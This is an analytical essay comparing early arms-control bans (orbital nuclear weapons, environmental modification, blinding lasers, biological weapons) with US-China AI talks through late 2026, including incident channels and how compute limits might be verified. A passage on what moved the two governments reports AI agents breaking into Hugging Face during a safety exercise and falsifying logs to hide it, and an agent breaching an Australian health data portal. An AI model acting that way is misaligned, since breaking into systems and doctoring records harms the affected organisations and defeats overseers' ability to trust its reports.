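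The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows how little American officials thought they were giving up. The military chiefs had wanted to keep the right to orbit small nuclear weapons, but Paul Nitze of the Defense Department said nobody had a clear idea why. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said the ban depended on few objects being in orbit, and that 100 to 500 would be worrying. Secretary of State Dean Rusk chose a UN resolution because it was not binding.

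Kennedy's government understood the weapon's effects, the stakes and the likely Soviet response, so this ban is not a counterexample. There is less evidence about what Soviet leaders knew, but their worry about inspection suggests they had thought about the terms.

The ban has no confirmed violations after almost 60 years, although the Soviet Union came close to its limits. From 1969 to 1983 it deployed a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. American officials did not treat this as a breach.

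The treaty now faces a more serious test. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Vladimir Putin denied. In November 2026 German media reported that NATO intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite that year (The Straits Times, *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite*). Nobody had independently verified the reports (International Business Times UK, *NATO Pledges To Defend Space as Reports Warn of Russian Nuclear Satellite*), and the Kremlin dismissed them. Russia has also stopped giving the UN information about its military satellites (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). Trackers can still see the satellites but find it harder to tell what they are for.

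If the accusation is true, Russia wants the weapon to destroy satellites, a purpose that hardly mattered when states agreed to the ban. The 1963 estimate dealt with orbital weapons mainly as a way to bomb the ground, which missiles did better. Only 24 satellites were in orbit then, so there was little to gain by destroying them all. Moscow gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the ban in 1963. It could give up much more by complying today, because Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites.

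### Weather weapons and blinding lasers

The 1977 convention on environmental modification bans military techniques that alter the environment in widespread, long-lasting or severe ways. Its negotiators listed earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents among the possible effects, though no army knew how to produce any of them.

The United States did have experience of rainmaking. Between 1967 and 1972, its aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions over Southeast Asia, seeding clouds to turn enemy supply routes to mud. Military intelligence estimated that the seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30% in some areas but could not verify this, so after five years the government still had not established whether the weapon worked.

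States again gave up little. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season, so smaller efforts remain legal. No state is known to have broken the convention, but this is weak evidence of its strength, because no state is known to have had a technique worth using on that scale.

The convention is a partial counterexample. The rainmaking record is good evidence that American officials did not know the effects of the one technique they had tried, and nobody knew whether other techniques were possible. But the record does not show what American or Soviet leaders thought would happen if a rival learned to control the weather, and they may have considered that question carefully.

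Governments knew much more about blinding lasers before they banned them in 1995. The International Committee of the Red Cross had held expert meetings on them from 1989 to 1991, and manufacturers had built working weapons. China was offering one for sale in 1995, and the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon had long opposed a ban, but it changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled the Army's laser the following month.

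The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows those that armies use to measure distances or guide bombs, even if they sometimes cause blindness. Governments understood the technology before they agreed to the ban. They gave up a real weapon but kept the military uses of lasers they valued most. More than 100 states have joined, and no party is known to have used a banned laser in war.

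### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. His government had reviewed its policy for six months, and he had discussed it with the National Security Council a week earlier. His advisers gave several reasons:

- Diseases take days to disable an enemy, and wind or infection could carry them back to American troops or allies.
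- Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack.
- Biological weapons could be cheap enough for small states to build, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from having them.
- The government was under attack at home for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and nerve gas from an army test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to use biological weapons, and they had some reason to think the weapons worked. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, notes that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas.

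The public explanation that the weapons were too unpredictable was therefore doubtful, but Nixon may not have based his decision on it. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. If the recollection is accurate, Nixon saw no use for biological weapons even if they worked perfectly.

President Nixon had not mastered the details when he renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His announcement left it unclear whether the ban covered toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, and he did not add them until February 1970. But he knew roughly what the weapons did and understood the stakes. He also thought the United States should give them up whatever its rivals did, so he did not need a treaty or a trustworthy partner.

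### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

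Inspection would have been difficult because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. It also seemed less important to the Nixon administration because the United States was already destroying its stockpile, so Soviet cheating would leave the country no worse off than if there had been no treaty.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up a secret organisation called Biopreparat, which developed weapons under the cover of civilian research. By the late 1980s the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The truth about the programme emerged after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president,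 admitted its existence in 1992.

Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, so the argument that persuaded Nixon applied equally to Leonid Brezhnev. The two governments reached opposite conclusions partly because researchers learned to combine genes from different organisms in 1972 and 1973, after Nixon had made his decision. According to later accounts, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov convinced Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce far better weapons. If those accounts are right, learning something true about the technology made Soviet leaders more eager to race.

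Soviet leaders may also have misjudged the Americans. Some Soviet officials believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Garthoff later suggested that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Soviet leaders may have armed because they wrongly feared that the United States was cheating, or because they knew it had disarmed and saw a chance to have the weapons alone. The available evidence does not show which belief mattered more.

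The convention is a poor counterexample. Nixon understood the technology well enough, and one superpower was secretly breaking the treaty before it took effect, so the two did not successfully coordinate.

### Whether it is enough to know the price

A defender of the strong form can reply that all these leaders knew they were giving up little, and that this was all they needed to understand. This is largely true. Crozier's five-year limit was a sensible way to deal with ignorance, because a state that later found bombing useful would not have to wait long for the ban to expire.

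A leader doesn't have to understand the technology to know that a promise would require him to give up little. He only has to ask his generals whether they have the weapon or plan to build it. If that counts as understanding, almost every leader who signs an agreement understands enough. Independent evidence of what leaders knew gives less support to the view that they must understand a technology before agreeing on it.

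| Agreement | Evidence of what leaders knew | What they gave up | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Nobody could know what future aircraft would do | A weapon that barely existed, for five years | Yes, but only for shallow coordination |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 and 1967 | American leaders had compared the weapon with missiles and expected little from it | A weapon that both could build but did not need | No |
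| Environmental modification, 1977 | American officials did not know if rainmaking worked | Mostly techniques that did not exist | Partly |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nixon had a six-month review | The United States had already disarmed, and the Soviet Union cheated | No |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Experts had studied weapons that already worked | A weapon close to production | No |

The balloon declaration shows that states can coordinate on a technology their leaders do not understand. It leaves open whether they can do so when the limits require sacrifice. The blinding laser protocol required the clearest sacrifice of a weapon that a signatory still wanted, and governments understood that weapon well.

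### Whether early bans are cheap but fragile

These cases suggest that states can easily ban a useless weapon, but that the ban will fail once the weapon becomes useful. The history of bombing from the air fits this pattern well. So does the biological convention, if it was genetic engineering that tempted Soviet leaders to break it. The orbital ban would fit if Russia broke it to destroy satellites, but so far it has outlasted most Cold War arms treaties.

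Five treaties are too few to establish a pattern. If two of them failed and they were a random sample of early bans, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 5% to 85%. They are not a random sample, because historians pay more attention to weapons that later became important. The count would also change if it included another ban from the 1899 conference, on shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas, since both sides fired gas shells by the million in the First World War.

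Even if early bans fail more often, leaders' ignorance may not be the reason. American leaders had studied both biological and orbital weapons carefully, but only the ban on orbital weapons held during the Cold War. Missiles remained a better way to deliver a nuclear warhead, so neither superpower had much reason to put one in orbit. Soviet leaders, however, expected biological weapons to improve and knew that no inspectors would check for them.

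## Artificial intelligence: what leaders say and what they have agreed

The states that banned bombing from balloons in 1899 gave up a weapon that barely existed. The United States and China are negotiating over artificial intelligence while racing to build it, so a serious limit would require them to give up something immediately. Between late 2023 and November 2026 they agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about accidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions, but neither agreed to slow down.

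### From Bletchley Park to Lima

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on AI. The declaration is weak evidence of what the American and Chinese presidents understood, because neither attended the summit.

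Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, which Fudan University describes as the origin of the official dialogue. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

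The American and Chinese governments may have differed more in their aims than in their expertise. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries also took part. According to the same account, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady its relationship with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI.

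Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This required nothing new of the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human "in the loop". China had not made the same promise before, but nobody has suggested that it wanted to hand the decision to a computer.

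The Geneva channel lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Someone who had advised his incoming team to continue the talks recalled that the team took a far more hands-off view and did not seem very interested.

### Three summits in 2026

That view changed in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites officials who said both governments were alarmed by Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The announcement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), set no agenda.

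Officials held the first session in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. China's commerce ministry said it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). After the summit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz notes that the fact sheet left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

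Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States. On 10 November he said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. No written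 statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so Bessent's account is the only source for its exact terms.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue held its own November session. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe what the presidents discussed and mention no exchange of testing methods.

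| Date | What the two governments agreed | What it costs them | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI may cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together | Nothing | Shallow |
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | An option neither is known to want | Shallow |
| May 2026 | To hold a dialogue | Nothing | Shallow |
| September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | Some secrecy after an accident | Shallow |
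| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions (Bessent's account) | Possibly speed in battle, but the terms are undefined | Shallow unless they define it strictly |
| November 2026 | To create "joint guardrails" (Trump's account) | Unknown | Too vague to classify |

### What an incident channel can do

A channel for governments to communicate about AI incidents is a shallow form of cooperation, but it could still prevent a war. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments with deep mutual mistrust could misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

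Suppose an AI system from one country breaks into a power company in another, and the victim's government at first thinks there is a 40% chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that the first government would report a real accident 90% of the time, and would falsely claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. If it reports an accident, the victim should lower its estimate to 18%. If it sends no message, the victim should raise its estimate to 82%, so having a channel for reporting accidents also makes silence more alarming.

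The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the channel depends on how many accidents the first government learns about. If it learns of so few that it reports only 30% of all accidents, a message is equally likely after an attack and after an accident, so the victim's estimate stays at 40%. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

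As with a nuclear hotline, leaders do not need to know much about the technology to want such a channel.

### How much the leaders' words reveal

The leaders' public statements on AI reveal more about some of the four levels of understanding (effects, stakes, interaction and the rival's view) than about others.

The leaders are vague about AI's effects. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Back in Washington, he said the problem was that "it may be too super", but he did not identify anything that could go wrong on either occasion. Xi named a specific danger, the loss of human control, but the Chinese account includes no explanation of how he thinks it might happen. Bessent was more concrete when he talked about cyberattacks and testing models before release.

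Trump is much clearer about what there is to gain from AI. He said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

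His record on interaction is mixed. When he discussed limiting chip sales to China, he pointed out that China would make its own chips if the United States stopped selling them. Strategic understanding requires this kind of reasoning about a rival's response. But when he speaks of the race as a whole, he describes a contest that somebody wins, and he leaves out the outcome in which both sides lose control. The British officer who wrote about railways in 1903 had a similar gap in his list of outcomes.

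Bessent's CNBC interview is a better test than a speech because he had to answer questions. The interviewer asked how the United States could work with China to limit military AI and still win the race. Bessent replied that these were "two very different" matters and that keeping humans involved had nothing to do with competition. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. If Liao is right, human involvement does affect competition, because waiting for a person to approve an attack puts a military at a disadvantage, and each side has a reason to make the approval as quick as possible. Bessent may have overlooked this, or he may have had in mind a rule so loose that it would slow nobody down.

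Each government also seems to think the other's AI is more dangerous. Bessent said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough (ThePrint). In Tan's model, if leaders each trust their own engineers more than the other side's, a greater fear of catastrophe gives them a stronger reason to race.

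The United States and China describe their agreement in different words. The White House said in September that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Three days after the fact sheet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still referred to a dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported. Trump had presented the new name as one Xi liked. The name itself hardly matters, but a leader who misjudges what a rival thinks of it can also misjudge how dangerous the rival thinks the technology is.

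All this evidence comes from speeches, interviews and official announcements. Leaders may hold back some of what they know to reassure investors, or claim more than they believe when they want to reassure voters. Briefing papers and minutes helped historians judge what Truman and Kosygin understood, but the equivalent records on AI are still secret.

### Rejecting brakes while approving talks

In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the talks with Trump's public position. The contrast was sharper in November, when he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, then promised joint guardrails with China a day or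 two later.

The statements are compatible if Trump objects mainly to rules that a large group of countries would write, or that would slow American companies. An incident channel is neither kind of rule, and a rule about humans in military decisions need not be either. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

His administration's other decisions fit this reading. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, a rule meant to keep China behind. The Treasury, which also leads the safety talks, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the end of September, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare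 Command to expand military use of AI and drones. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, concluded that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

### What moved the two governments

The most obvious possible cause is a pair of security incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what VOA describes as a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

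Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, and officials were discussing an emergency channel before that month's summit, so these incidents cannot explain the decision to talk or the idea of the channel. They may have made the channel more urgent and influenced its design. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, a scenario that closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published three weeks before the September summit, Xiao (2026) cited the growing number of incidents as one reason why two years without official talks had been remarkable.

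The timing fits the alarm over Mythos much better. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the dialogue for more than a year, and the adviser who had urged that the dialogue continue said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". If he was right, information about what a model could do changed American policy before any disaster. But the evidence comes from people talking to journalists just before a summit, when officials had reason to show that the trip was about more than trade. The Chinese government's announcement in May did not mention Mythos or any alarm.

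Experts probably had some influence on the contents. After the May summit, a Tsinghua specialist whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China dismissed a sweeping agreement as unrealistic. She recommended exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, talks about terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. By November the two governments had announced an incident channel, and Bessent expected exchanges on testing. Haas tells researchers to look for this sort of match, but it does not show that the experts caused the outcome. Governments had considered a channel before her proposal appeared, and anyone looking for measures that two mistrustful rivals might accept could have drawn up a similar list.

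The first session of the AI dialogue was part of a round of trade talks, and the same summits produced plans for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of a trade truce to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China also had a reason to be agreeable about AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a spiral of American export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, described the AI dialogue as part of building a stable relationship with the United States, and China had apparently seen the Geneva talks two years earlier in the same way.

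But trade does not explain why the governments chose to discuss AI, since they could have discussed only other issues, such as soybeans and fentanyl. Most likely, fear of new models put AI on the agenda, and the trade talks gave officials a place to discuss it and a reason to report progress. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) likewise said in September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda.

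Trump's turn towards guardrails in November may have had domestic causes as well. Voters from both parties had just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unrestricted building of data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. These pressures could have made him want to be seen acting on AI even if he had learned nothing new about it.

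### Ignorance, ambition and the need for a crisis

People who think leaders have not yet grasped the danger can point to how little those leaders say about it. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war are still lacking. If so, presidents are unlikely to have read any. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Trump has not addressed that possibility in public. On this view, better briefings would help, and Liao wants governments to do this "homework" before they suffer terrible consequences.

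The evidence fits the opposite view at least as well. Bessent has talked about testing, human control and misunderstandings, but in the same month he said the United States "must stay ahead". He appears to think the danger is a reason to lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September agreements. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither country has much reason to freeze the race, because the United States would have to stop extending its lead and China would have to accept being behind. The Soviet Union became more willing to limit missiles once it had drawn level with the United States. If McGuire is right, more information about the danger would change policy only if it also changed how much leaders value winning.

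Katja Grace, who studies expert opinion on AI, argued in April 2026 that coordination is easier than people suppose. She made a related argument in a 2022 essay that listed valuable technologies societies had slowed or avoided, including human cloning and geoengineering. Events since April give her some support. The governments had no official dialogue then, but within about four months they agreed on an incident channel, and they kept talking through a dispute over chips. Other countries have refused to choose sides. Australia and Singapore signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November, and within days both were discussing AI cooperation with Beijing, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in The Standard. Kazakhstan belongs to both the American-led group, Pax Silica, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China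 launched in July.

However, all of these steps required little sacrifice. They are good evidence that the United States and China can coordinate on AI at least to some extent, but they show little about whether either would give up something it wants. Grace's examples have a similar weakness, because no great power expected cloning to decide who would dominate the world, as Trump expects AI to do.

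Chatham House, which blames the deadlock on conflicting interests, argued in March 2026 that only a crisis would move the main powers. Two months later they agreed to talk without one, unless a frightening new model counts as a crisis. The argument was therefore wrong about talks, though a crisis may still be necessary for an agreement on limits. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small crisis, and the governments responded with a promise of better communication. Defenders of the argument can say that the incident was too small, but unless they specify in advance how large a crisis has to be, they could say the same of any incident that fails to produce a treaty.

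A larger crisis might also push the rivals apart. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis helped produce the partial test ban, but both superpowers had been through that crisis and neither could treat it as the other's accident. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Bessent's argument that American laboratories must stay ahead would become more persuasive in Washington. Leaders would be more likely to respond with restraint if they already agreed on how to establish what had happened.

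### What a deeper agreement would have to check

Bessent's military rule could become a deep agreement, since it might require armies to give up speed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision, but he may be able to do little more than approve it. Inspectors would have to know how the command system works in wartime, which armies are very reluctant to show a rival. Even then, engineers could change the software to remove the approval step after the inspectors had left.

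A limit on building powerful models would be easier to check, because training them takes enormous numbers of chips. Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, can in theory do around 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. To finish such a run in 100 days, a state would need about 290,000 chips of that speed, which would draw some 400 megawatts. Satellite pictures, chip sales and electricity records would probably reveal a site of that size.

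A state that cheated slowly would be harder to catch. If it trained the model over 1,000 days, it would need only 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. If its engineers found a training method ten times as efficient, it could build an equally capable model without breaking the rule, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

An agreement to test models before release would require different checks. Each state would need to know that the other had tested the model it actually released, and that the tests were honest. Once a company publishes an open model, which anyone can download, nobody can recall it, so the checks would have to come before publication. China is promoting its open models around the world.

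Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI by six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Even if each method had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, all six together would have an 88% chance, provided they failed independently. Arms inspections were so hard to accept because they could expose other secrets, and devices that report only whether a chip is being used within the rules could reduce that exposure. But Baker and colleagues warned that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been rigorously tested.

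Export controls may make this kind of checking harder. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips. As long as Chinese laboratories depend on American designs, the United States can keep track of many of their chips and could build security features into them. If China replaces those designs with its own, checking would require it to put comparable features into its chips and let Americans examine them, and the United States would have to offer China the same access.
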